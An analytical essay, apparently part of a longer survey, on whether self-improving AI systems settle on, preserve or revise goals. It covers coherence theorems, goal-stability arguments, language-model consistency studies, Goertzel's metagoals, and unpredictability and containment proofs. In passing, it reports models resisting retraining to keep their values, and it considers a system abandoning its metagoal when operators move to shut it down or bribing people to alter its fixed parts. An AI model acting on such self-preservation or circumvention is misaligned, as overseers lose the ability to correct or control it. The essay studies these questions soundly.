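Omohundro based his argument on the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s and later economists extended. He said that an agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. People in AI safety often call such results coherence theorems. A system is coherent to the degree that its choices fit one consistent set of preferences. Critics have questioned whether coherence implies much about behaviour, and whether people who cite the theorems describe them accurately.

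Shah raised the first problem in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Coherence arguments are supposed to show that an incoherent agent follows a dominated strategy, meaning some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's objection to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

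The first premise is easy to prove. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch, and let h* be the exact history of its twitches. Then define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot maximises this function perfectly. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, gives the more familiar example of a passenger who pays for a series of flights and ends up back at home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped the passenger, but the passenger doesn't mind, having wanted the trip. Anyone watching Omohundro's driver go round the San Francisco Bay would likewise need to know whether the driver enjoyed driving to judge whether the trip was a waste.

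Grace nevertheless thinks Shah's conclusion goes too far. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour, but *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that it still pushes systems in that direction. For example, if the driver cares only about where to be, repairing the loop means going to one city and staying there, which looks much more goal-directed than circling. A coherent robot could aim to twitch, but repairing a system that people trained to get things done is unlikely to produce that aim.

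The argument becomes stronger if it limits what an agent can value. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a world in which each state and action completely determine the next state, and an agent that values only the state at some final time. Some behaviour is then inconsistent. Suppose the agent can reach either X or Y from each of two starting points, and it goes to X from the first and Y from the second. No utility function over final states can explain both choices unless the agent values X and Y equally. This result depends on the agent caring only about the final state. To apply it to a real AI, one would first have to show that the AI's values are mainly about outcomes.

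Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, raised the other problem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes. It shows that an agent's preferences match the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or regards them as equally good.
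- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if it ranks Y between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them it prefers.

*There are no coherence theorems* points out that neither this theorem nor the others people cite state that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. To reach that conclusion, one must also show, for each axiom, that an agent that violates it risks following such a strategy. The money pump argument does this for transitivity, but completeness is harder to defend.

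Suppose an AI has separate drives for curiosity and caution, with no rate of exchange between them, and accepts a rewrite only if it lowers neither score. Its present design scores 6 for curiosity and 6 for caution. Design Y scores 9 and 2, and design X scores 5 and 5. The AI has no overall preference between its present design and Y. If it treated such options as interchangeable, a trader could lead it from its present design to Y and then to X, which scores lower than the present design on both drives. But the AI rejects the move to Y because it lowers the caution score, so the trader cannot lead it into that loss, even though it has no single utility function.

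However, the veto can block rewrites that would together benefit every drive. Suppose that one possible rewrite would raise curiosity's score by 10 points and lower caution's by 1, and another would do the reverse. If the drives consider each rewrite separately, they will reject both, but accepting both would leave each drive 9 points better off. Even if only one rewrite will become available, and a coin toss decides which, each drive can expect to gain 4.5 points by agreeing in advance to accept it. A general agreement to accept any rewrite that raises the total score would work much like a shared utility function. Omohundro's pressure towards an explicit goal therefore still applies in a weaker form, as a reason for the drives to reach an agreement. The terms would depend on how much influence each drive had at the time.

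One critic objected that Thornley's standard would also mean there are no impossibility theorems about voting, such as Arrow's, since these depend on assumptions too. Thornley replied, in an exchange included in *There are no coherence theorems*, that he was using earlier writers' own definition of a coherence theorem, and that no theorem satisfies it. He seems to be right about that. But Omohundro needs only the weaker claim that breaking the axioms tends to leave a capable system worse off, and whether that is true depends more on the system's circumstances than on any theorem.

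The axioms also apply only to an agent's preferences at a single moment. An agent that prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday can satisfy all four axioms on both days. An agent's values can therefore drift while its preferences remain coherent at each step, so the claim that a self-improving system will settle on a lasting goal needs further support.

### Why a system would fix its goal

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why training should produce a mind with a fixed top-level goal that directs all its other thinking. People can plan towards almost any end, which has given them enormous advantages over other apes. Yet their goals often change, and they often welcome the change. The skills that make them capable work equally well for many goals, so it is unclear why a capable AI would need to devote them all to one. nostalgebraist accepted the standard argument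 that a mind with a fixed goal would protect that goal, but pointed out that this does not explain how the mind came to have it.

Rob Bensinger replied that a system doesn't need a stable goal to want one. The system at one moment, which he called a time-slice, does better by its own standards if later time-slices share its goal. All the time-slices can agree that stability is best while disagreeing about which goal to make stable. The discussion also used the example of a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Her human self has reason to cure the condition or chain up the werewolf. If neither self can control the other, they may do better to compromise than to keep undoing each other's work.

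By this reasoning, cousin_it's agent that saves people on Mondays and kills them on Tuesdays would probably not stay that way. On a Monday, it would have reason to make sure it kept saving people the next day, and on a Tuesday, it would have reason to make sure it kept killing them. Whichever version first became able to rewrite the other might make its own behavior permanent, so someone trying to predict the result would need to know on which day that happened.

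Bensinger's reply holds only if the system cares about what happens later, foresees that its goals will change, and can prevent the change. Salib doubts that the last condition holds at present, because developers have no reliable way to make a more capable AI share their goals, and an AI would face the same difficulty with its successor. If the AI put off improving itself because of this, its goals could stay as implicit as they were, and Omohundro's process would stall at the beginning. The process could resume once the AI found a reliable way to pass on its goals, and its successors could then also fix their goals most securely.

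Computing costs are another reason to expect an incomplete result. *Autonomous Systems Will Be Approximately Rational* (2013) gives the number of steps for a straightforward calculation of the best action as roughly

$$N\,S^{N}A^{N}$$

where S is the number of states the system can sense and A the number of actions. If N is the number of time steps ahead, a system with ten of each that plans ten steps ahead needs about 10²¹ computational steps. At a billion per second, that takes more than 30,000 years. Real systems have to approximate. With more resources, the paper expects their designs to progress from fixed responses through learning, memory and deliberation to self-improvement, with full rationality as the limit. It also expects sufficiently powerful systems to have the same drives long before they reach it. A system might therefore show a strong interest in resources and self-preservation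 while its final goal was still full of contradictions that it had not found worth repairing.

### Consistency in language models

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, describes Omohundro's arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". That paper and others, including *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* by Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), have since studied such incentives in formal models. Language models offer some indirect empirical evidence. Developers make each generation more capable, so any gain in consistency may come from the developers' work rather than from the models noticing and repairing their own flaws.

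Mantas Mazeika and colleagues present the main evidence for growing consistency in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 short descriptions, asked which outcome the model preferred, and fitted a utility function to the answers. They also checked sets of three outcomes for cycles, and found that the chance of a cycle was below 1 per cent in the largest models. For a model that answered by tossing a coin, the chance would be 25 per cent, because two of the eight possible patterns of three answers are cycles.

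*Revealed Rationality* (2026) takes the result to show that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals. This fits the distinction between having a utility function and having a particular one, since a model can become more consistent without its goals improving. The models' beliefs may be less orderly than their preferences. The same paper reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models did not correctly apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. Training the models on the predictions of a program that did apply it improved their performance dramatically. The researchers, not the models, initiated this change towards rationality.

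Some apparent preferences may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested language models' preferences on cultural questions and found them highly unstable across formats. Their tests covered a narrower subject than Mazeika's, but such instability would matter to Omohundro's argument, because a model that is consistent within each format can still be open to a money pump. Suppose a model ranks A first, then B, then C under one wording, but C first, then A, then B under another. Neither ranking contains a cycle, yet a trader could use the first wording to sell the model A in exchange for C, and the second to sell it C in exchange for A, collecting a fee each time.

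In other experiments, some models acted to keep their existing values when they expected retraining to change them. This is closer to what Omohundro predicted, but a model can resist a particular change without having a single goal behind all its choices.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examined longer pieces of work. Its researchers had models attempt the same tasks repeatedly and separated their errors into bias, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that differs. For a numerical answer y and a correct answer t, the division is

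$$E[(y-t)^2] = (E[y]-t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

If the correct answer is 0, a model that always answers 10 has an average squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 10 half the time and −10 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This share was not reliably smaller in larger models, and in several settings it was greater than in smaller ones.

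These results do not contradict Mazeika's. A model can give consistent answers to short questions about its preferences and still act inconsistently during a long task, such as rewriting a complex program. If current models began to modify themselves, many of their mistakes might look more like accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would favour the drift of position one over Omohundro's convergence, at least early on. But a model whose actions vary may still have a stable goal. If it improved its own ability to pursue that goal, its actions would become more consistent without any change in the goal itself.

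## Position three: goals should change, at a controlled pace

Yudkowsky fears that a self-improving AI will lock in the wrong goal, and Omohundro expects it to lock in some goal. Other AI researchers think a capable system should not settle on a permanent goal. People, the only general intelligences observed so far, pursue many aims at once and revise them as they learn. Designers would have to choose a permanent top-level goal while knowing less than the system eventually will, and their mistakes would become permanent too. Even if the goal's wording stays fixed, its meaning may change as the system learns. For example, a machine built to maximise diamonds may have to reinterpret its goal when it learns that carbon atoms are made of smaller particles.

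The researchers in this group all want something to guide how goals change. Richard Loosemore relies on many constraints that limit one another, and Pei Wang relies on learning from experience. Ben Goertzel proposes a metagoal, which is a goal about how a system's other goals may change.

### Many weak constraints

Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) takes its title from a scenario by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which an all-powerful computer maximises human pleasure by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks only one kind of design, which he calls "Canonical Logical AI", would do this. Such an AI describes the world in statements made of clearly defined symbols, stores its goals in the same form, and maximises expected utility.

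His alternative, "swarm relaxation", consists of many elements that keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many of the weak constraints between them as possible. The system's motivation works the same way, so a single badly worded goal cannot control it. This design protects well against one large error but poorly against many small errors in the same direction. Suppose the drip scores +10 for pleasure and −3 on each of nine other constraints, such as consent and health. Its total is −17, so the system rejects it. If a faulty rewrite deletes one of the nine constraints, the total is −14 and the system still rejects the drip. But if a long series of rewrites weakens each of the nine from −3 to −1, the total rises to +1 and the system approves it.

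Loosemore counts no working general intelligences of the logical kind and about seven billion of the swarm kind, namely people. People are good evidence that a mind can work this way, but weaker evidence that such a mind would be safe, since they cannot rewrite their own brains and some of them do terrible things anyway. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore predicts that artificial swarm systems will be inherently stable but acknowledges that nobody has built a complete one.

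### Noticing a mistake without wanting to fix it

Loosemore also expects badly designed systems to repair themselves. An intelligent machine will know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short. If its engineers tell it that the drip plan results from a design error, it has every reason to take them seriously. A machine that carried on regardless would be following what Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", treating its conclusions as beyond question while knowing they could be wrong. He thinks a machine that could ignore such a large contradiction would have ignored others during its development, and so would never have become superintelligent. He expects a capable machine to notice the problem and redesign itself as a swarm system. He thinks this also refutes Omohundro's argument about AI drives.

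When Loosemore's longer version appeared on LessWrong, a commenter asked why the machine would switch to the goal its programmers intended. Suppose they define benevolence by a formula, B001, when they wanted B002. The AI may understand this, but a machine built to maximise B001 has no evident reason to start maximising B002. Loosemore replied that the commenter was repeating the standard view and that his paper had already refuted it.

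The commenter has the stronger argument, because an AI can make two kinds of mistake. It may wrongly calculate that the drip maximises B001, and knowing that it is fallible gives it a reason to check. Or B001 may be the wrong formula, in which case rechecking the calculation will produce the same answer. Suppose the two options score as follows, and the AI is 99 per cent sure that its programmers meant B002.

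| Option | Score under B001 | Score under B002 |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine drip | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary help | 60 | 80 |

An AI whose goal is B001 chooses the drip because it scores the drip at 100 and ordinary help at 60. Its near-certainty about what the programmers meant does not affect the choice. An AI with the same beliefs, but whose goal is to do whatever the programmers meant, chooses ordinary help. It gives the drip an expected score of 0.01 × 100, or 1, and ordinary help 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 80, or 79.8. People often resemble the first AI, in that someone who learns that a taste for sugar evolved because it led our ancestors to calories does not usually give up sweeteners.

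Loosemore's prediction therefore holds for a system that already cares about its designers' intentions, like Yudkowsky's 2001 design, which treats its supergoal as a hypothesis about something outside itself. The designers have to build in that concern early, when the system may not yet understand what they mean.

Loosemore does propose something like this, "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI could satisfy such a check by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore answered that the AI would have to ask them before rewiring them, and that designers can rank efficiency well below the check. This reply is fair if the check comes before every action. But a check that always overrides the rest of the system is close to being the single top-level rule that a swarm of weak constraints was supposed to make unnecessary.

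### Goals that outgrow their origins

Wang's view comes from his work on NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) describes NARS as a general-purpose system designed to work with insufficient knowledge and resources, in which evidence can change any belief. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as people do.

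*Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012) argues that an AGI system should always have several separately specified goals. Some are precise enough for the system to achieve fully, and others are so vague that it can achieve them only in part. The goals restrict one another and change over time. Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* distinguishes original goals, which someone gives to the system, from derivative goals, which the system produces from the original ones.

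Derived goals in NARS resemble Yudkowsky's subgoals in that they serve a parent goal, but they also provide independent motivation (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021, *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*). In Yudkowsky's scheme, a commuter who loses their job has no further reason to drive to work. Wang's scheme allows for someone who takes up running to lose weight and keeps running after losing it.

This arrangement is practical because a system that has limited resources and must act quickly cannot keep recalculating whether each derived goal still serves the goal it was derived from. But it also makes the system's later goals harder and harder to predict from its original ones. An observer would also need to know the system's history, and two copies with different experiences could end up with different goals. Wang's account explains why a learning system's goals would change, but it sets no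 limit on how far they can change.

### From steadfast to open-ended systems

Goertzel, who works on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, at first wanted goals to stay the same. In *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), he called a system "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. His proposed design, GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture), has a goal evaluator, separate from the part that changes, which scores every possible future world. One program searches for new versions of the system, another predicts which worlds each version would lead to, and a fixed program installs the version with the highest expected score. Because the goal includes keeping this arrangement, the system should keep it.

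He conjectured that one could prove this if the evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He had sketched some proofs, but thought the theorems were weak.

Mike Tintner, a member of the same mailing list, objected that a steadfast AGI is a contradiction. He argued that people convert from religion to atheism, or from selfishness to altruism, and that a system incapable of such conversions would really be just a narrow AI. Goertzel replied with the example of a man whose one aim is to do what an alien god on a mountain wants. If the god tells him to make art and invent new things, he can be very creative without ever changing his aim. This answers the charge that a fixed goal prevents creativity, but not Tintner's other point that a mind might have good reasons to change its aim.

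Goertzel thought that preserving a formally defined goal was probably easier than updating it as the world changes while keeping to its spirit, which is subjective. He had seen a related difficulty in experiments with a probabilistic reasoning program. He gave it an inconsistent set of beliefs and had it replace one belief at a time with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes it ended up with beliefs very different from the originals, even though a consistent set was close to the originals. If goals behave the same way, a system that resolves its conflicts one by one could change its goals much more than it needs to.

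Five years later, Goertzel had moved away from fixed goals. In his review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) contrasted systems that maximise a reward with the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. They see intelligence as mainly self-organisation and growth beyond one's earlier form, in close contact with an environment that is also changing. Goertzel concluded that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mistaken the dangers of reward maximisers for dangers of AI in general, which supports his case against delaying AGI. However, the future he described was open and uncertain, so even if it is less likely to contain a paperclip maximiser, it is no easier to predict.

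### Metagoals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) tries to recover some of that predictability. Some of his metagoals aim to keep goals stable, while others aim at moderated goal evolution, in which a system's top-level goals may change, even a great deal in the long run, but never too suddenly.

He rejects the usual ways of enforcing either. If designers make part of the program unchangeable, the adaptable parts will often find ways around it. The system can also ask or bribe people or other AIs to change that part, or negotiate with them to do so. Guardrails have the same weaknesses. Having one AI guard another, or several watch each other, works only if the guards have suitable motives. An exact copy of anyone's goals would not make a coherent goal system, because human values are too ambiguous and changeable.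 These objections also count against GOLEM, which had a fixed program at its centre and an outside judge.

His alternative is to make the system want to manage its goals sensibly. Let G(t) be its goals at time t, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. The system spends most of its effort on G(t), and some on a metagoal that requires each change in its goals to be smaller than the last by at least a fixed factor c, which is less than 1:

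$$d(G(t+N),\,G(t)) < c \cdot d(G(t),\,G(t-N))$$

N is the interval between comparisons. If c is 0.8, a change of 0.1 must be followed by one smaller than 0.08, then one smaller than 0.064, and so on. Goertzel expects the changes to shrink to slight fluctuations rather than stop, because the environment keeps disturbing the system. In a second, more flexible version, the metagoal itself may change, also by smaller and smaller steps. In a third, the measure d may change as well.

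In moderated goal evolution, designers choose a target for how much the goals may plausibly vary over an interval, and the metagoal moves the actual variation toward it. Suppose the target is 0.05 and the system estimates its present variation at 0.25, a gap of 0.20. If the gap shrinks by 20% each interval, the variation falls to about 0.07 after ten intervals. Taken literally, the rule also pushes a system to change its goals more if they vary less than the target.

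Another version caps the change in each interval at some amount k. The system then searches for rewrites that respect the cap, perhaps by simulating altered copies of itself. Goertzel relies on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a suitable process has at least one fixed point, a state it leaves unchanged, but provides no method for finding one. He thinks this version suits minds with far more computing power than people have. It would also encourage a system to stay simple enough to understand itself through these searches, though not necessarily simple enough for anyone else to understand.

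A cap on how fast goals can change makes a system's goals predictable in the near term. If goals are measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and can move by at most 0.01 a day, we can predict them to within 0.1 for the next ten days. After a hundred days of change in the same direction, they may have crossed the whole scale. The cap gives people time to notice the change and step in, if the system still lets them. It has to apply per day rather than per rewrite, because at 16 rewrites a second, the rate in Yudkowsky's two-year example, a cap of 0.01 per rewrite could let the goals cross the whole scale in about six seconds.

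### The contraction mapping theorem

The mathematics behind the first metagoal is a standard result. Take a space with a distance d in which every sequence that ought to converge has a point to converge to (mathematicians call it complete), and a rule F that turns each point into another. Suppose there is a number c below 1 such that, for any two points x and y,

$$d(F(x),\,F(y)) \le c \cdot d(x,\,y)$$

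Then exactly one point stays where it is when F acts on it, and repeated use of F leads there from any start.

Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 gives the weight a system places on caution, and each revision replaces x with 0.8x + 0.1. Here c is 0.8, and the resting point is 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. One system starts with no caution and another with the maximum.

| Revisions | Caution, starting from 0 | Caution, starting from 1 | Distance between the two |
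|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

After ten revisions the distance is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.11 of what it was. The theorem also limits how far each system can travel. If the first revision moves its goals by 0.1, all the revisions together can move them by at most

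$$0.1 + 0.08 + 0.064 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.8} = 0.5$$

Both systems in the table travel exactly that far. This is attractive for forecasting a system's goals, because measuring one revision gives a limit on all later ones. But the limit depends heavily on c. If c is 0.99, a first move of 0.1 allows a total of 10, which is no limit on a scale from 0 to 1.

With a true contraction, the final goals also depend only on the revision rule, however carefully designers choose the initial goals. The reckless system and the cautious one end up with the same goals. Designers can preserve their choice only by starting the system at or very near the resting point.

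### What would make self-modification contract

Goertzel's metagoal does not by itself satisfy the theorem's condition. The metagoal concerns successive revisions of one system, whereas the theorem requires any two systems to draw closer together. Suppose each revision multiplies a system's caution by 0.8 if it is below 0.5, and closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1 if it is above 0.5. Each change is then 0.8 times the one before, as the metagoal more or less requires, but a system that starts at 0.49 moves toward 0 and one that starts at 0.51 moves toward 1. After ten revisions, the difference between them has grown from 0.02 to about 0.89. The limit on total travel still holds, because it requires only that the steps shrink, but an observer who could not measure the starting point precisely could not predict which way the system would go.

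Goertzel lists seven ways the argument could fail. One is that there could be several resting points. Another is that rare disasters could outweigh ordinary progress. If 99 revisions in 100 shrink the distance between two systems by 20 per cent, but the hundredth multiplies it by 30, the average distance grows by about 9 per cent per revision. The system might also spend too little effort on its metagoal, or its environment might disturb its goals faster than it can steady them. Recursive self-improvement adds to the difficulty because each gain in ability may allow larger changes.

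Much depends on the measure d. Changing "protect people" to "protect people who agree" adds only two words but would greatly change what a system would do. If d didn't capture that difference, the goal would appear stable. If the system can also revise the measure, it could come to treat some kinds of change as unimportant and stop counting them. Goertzel requires each new measure to be close to the old one, as measured by the old one, but this again allows small steps to add up to a large change.

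Small disturbances can also add up to a large change in the goals. If they keep every revision at a size of about 0.001, in a random direction, a million revisions will typically move the goals a distance of 1, the full width of the scale. Goertzel argues that the metagoal prevents unlimited drift, but his formula compares each change only with the previous one, not with the original goals. Adding that comparison would pull the system back towards its starting point, but it would also reduce the freedom to develop that he wants to protect.

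He describes his proofs as rough sketches, and he wants to make it more likely that a system develops well, not to guarantee it. He suggests testing metagoals on today's simpler systems. A useful first experiment would be to start many copies of a system with slightly different goals, let them revise themselves, and measure whether the differences shrink.

### A stable bad goal, and a supergoal by another name

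Even a perfect contraction doesn't guarantee a good resting point. The rule in the table settles at a caution of 0.5, but the rule 0.8x settles just as reliably at 0. Moderated evolution avoids a permanent mistake of that kind, but only by leaving open where the goals end up.

In practice, Goertzel would combine the two policies in a hybrid metagoal that favours moderated evolution when conditions allow and stability when they do not. If the system falls far short of its goals for a long time, it leans towards changing them even when the formal conditions for change are not met. If survival or growth looks impossible under either policy, it may set both aside for "more adventurous self-modification". People do something similar in a crisis. For an AI, however, this exception could apply when its operators are about to switch it off, which is when they would most want to know what it will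 do.

The metagoal is also much like a supergoal. The system pursues it for its own sake and uses it to judge rewrites, including rewrites of its other goals. Unlike with a supergoal, the other goals do not derive from it. A system with a metagoal has an explicit standard for how its goals may change, though not for what they should be, so it does not lack a top-level goal in the way that a system with only a jumble of drives does.

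If designers fix the metagoal permanently, it becomes one of the immutable parts that Goertzel expects an adaptable system to work around, and he lists such erosion among his seven failures. If they let it change, they have to ask whether it will survive self-modification, as with any other goal. He hopes to avoid this dilemma by making the metagoal so central to the system's motives and its picture of itself that the system doesn't want to escape it. Such a system would protect its metagoal for the same reason that Yudkowsky's AI refused to give up G3.

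## Position four: behaviour is unpredictable even when the goal is known

Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Goertzel disagree about what will happen to a self-improving system's goals. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks its designers would struggle to predict its actions even if its goals never changed. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its terminal goals (another name for supergoals).

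Yampolskiy's examples are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the Go program AlphaZero. Even their developers did not know what these programs would do on each turn, only that they would try to win. He thinks the developers of a general AI are in the same position, but with more at stake, because any goal can be reached in countless ways and most of them have harmful side effects.

If he is right, giving a system an explicit supergoal will not make all of its behaviour predictable, though it may make some of it predictable.

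### A proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy's proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof rules out predicting every decision. Someone who predicted 95 decisions in 100 would still fall short of the superintelligence if its advantage lay in the other five, so the proof doesn't rule out that level of accuracy. A beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's move with certainty when only one move is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, but he expects its limits to be most severe for very capable systems in unfamiliar domains.

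The inference that anyone who can predict the system's decisions must be equally smart is also doubtful. Someone with a copy of the program and unlimited paper could work out each decision by hand, perhaps over millions of years, by following instructions they did not understand. They would predict the system perfectly without becoming any smarter. The proof is more convincing for people who have to predict without such help and in the time available. That is the usual situation, but the obstacle is then a lack of speed and resources, which is weaker than a logical impossibility.

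The proof also doesn't rule out guarantees about a system's behaviour. Designers can sometimes guarantee a property of every action without knowing which action the system will take. If a chess program chooses only from a list of legal moves, its programmers can be certain that it will never move a bishop like a knight, even if they can't guess any of its moves. The proof alone therefore doesn't establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible.

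Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. This distinguishes a clever move from a random one. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair can't predict the next toss, but the result doesn't change what they believe about the coin, so their Bayesian surprise is zero. If a spectator gives a queen sacrifice a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and becomes certain that it was sound when it wins the game, the surprise is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. As a rule of thumb, Yampolskiy expects surprise to grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system.

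### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved a firmer impossibility result in 1936: no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. If such a decider existed, it could be used to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if the decider's answer is yes, and halts if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the decider predicted, so the decider is wrong.

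Watching a program run may also fail to show whether it will halt. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a machine with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts, so someone who gave up after 47 million steps would not have seen it halt.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for all of them which have it. The theorem does not apply to a program's text, so anyone can still check whether a program is longer than 100 lines. To see why it applies to harm, take any program P and input I, and write a new program:

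```
run P on input I
then carry out a harmful action
```

P runs in isolation, so it can't do harm itself. The new program therefore does harm if and only if P halts. A checker that could always tell whether such programs do harm could also tell whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues use this argument to claim that nobody can be sure of containing a superintelligence. They define containment as a procedure that blocks the system's program if running it would harm people, and allows it otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Predicting whether it will do harm would then require predicting arbitrary programs, so no single algorithm can make that prediction in every case. By the same theorem, no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it is superintelligent, so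 people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived.

The Max Planck Society titled its press release about the paper *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond what the theorem proves. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checking might, at best, make the chance of error as small as one likes, though never zero. They also point out that people run billions of programs every day without formal proof that their phones will not start a nuclear war, but they are unsure whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

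### Checking one program instead of every program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published within weeks by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. Anyone can predict a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

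Alfonseca and colleagues had considered this objection. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software meets a specification, which is called formal verification. But the paper argues that this works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a system able to tackle epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. Similarly, a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for the ones they choose.

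CSER is right about the theorem, but designers have another way around it. The containment procedure in the paper has to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Designers can instead use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and reject those programs too. Suppose the checker examines 1,000 programs, proves that 300 are safe, finds 200 harmful and cannot decide about the other 500. The designers run only the 300. They may reject hundreds of harmless programs, but they run no harmful ones. A time limit can also make programs easier to check. If the program above can run P for at most a million steps, the checker can run P for that long and see whether it halts.

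Engineers can prove that a controller never exceeds a certain voltage, but to prove that an AI never harms anyone, they would need a formal definition of harm and an accurate model of the world. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes a ready-made instruction that harms people, so it is clear what the checker must look for. A real AI might act by sending messages, and whether a message does harm depends partly on who reads it. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and considers their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

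### When the program keeps changing

Self-modification makes it harder to use only verified programs. Yampolskiy accepted in 2015 that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem posed by Rice's theorem. But a proof of safety holds only for particular code, so the program must be verified again whenever its code changes. He suspected that verifying a program again after a small change would be easier than verifying a completely new one.

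A self-improving AI could restrict itself to rewrites it can prove safe. However, this rule would be part of its code, so every rewrite would also have to preserve the rule. If one version adopted a rewrite without a proof, the safety guarantee would no longer cover its successors.

The rule would also block some improvements. If the AI found a rewrite that would make it ten times faster, and every test suggested that the rewrite was safe, it would still have to reject the rewrite if it couldn't find a proof. A company competing with less careful rivals would be tempted to relax the rule. Even a careful AI might find few acceptable rewrites, since Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about successors that reason as it does.

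An AI without an explicit supergoal has a more basic problem because, like Yudkowsky's adding machine, it has no description of its goal to check a rewrite against. It could still prove other things about a rewrite, such as that the new code never writes outside its own memory. An explicit supergoal doesn't make a system's actions predictable, but it helps by giving a verifier a goal to check rewrites against.

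The AI, like its designers, has difficulty predicting a more capable system. If its successor will be smarter, it has to approve the successor's design without knowing everything the successor will do. Yampolskiy calls this limit Vinge's Principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. The AI can't avoid the problem by simulating itself completely. Yampolskiy explains that a complete model would fill the AI's memory and leave no room to record the result. Any memory the AI added would become part of the system, so the model would have to include it too.

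In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) grants that people can fully verify and control a program that only plays tic-tac-toe. He concentrates on recursively self-improving superintelligence because it is the hardest case, and a solution to it would also cover easier ones. He quotes Yudkowsky's objection that calling Friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy's proof and Rice's theorem do not rule out an AI that adopts only rewrites it can prove safe, but they also do not show that anyone can build a useful one.

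### Prediction at a coarser grain

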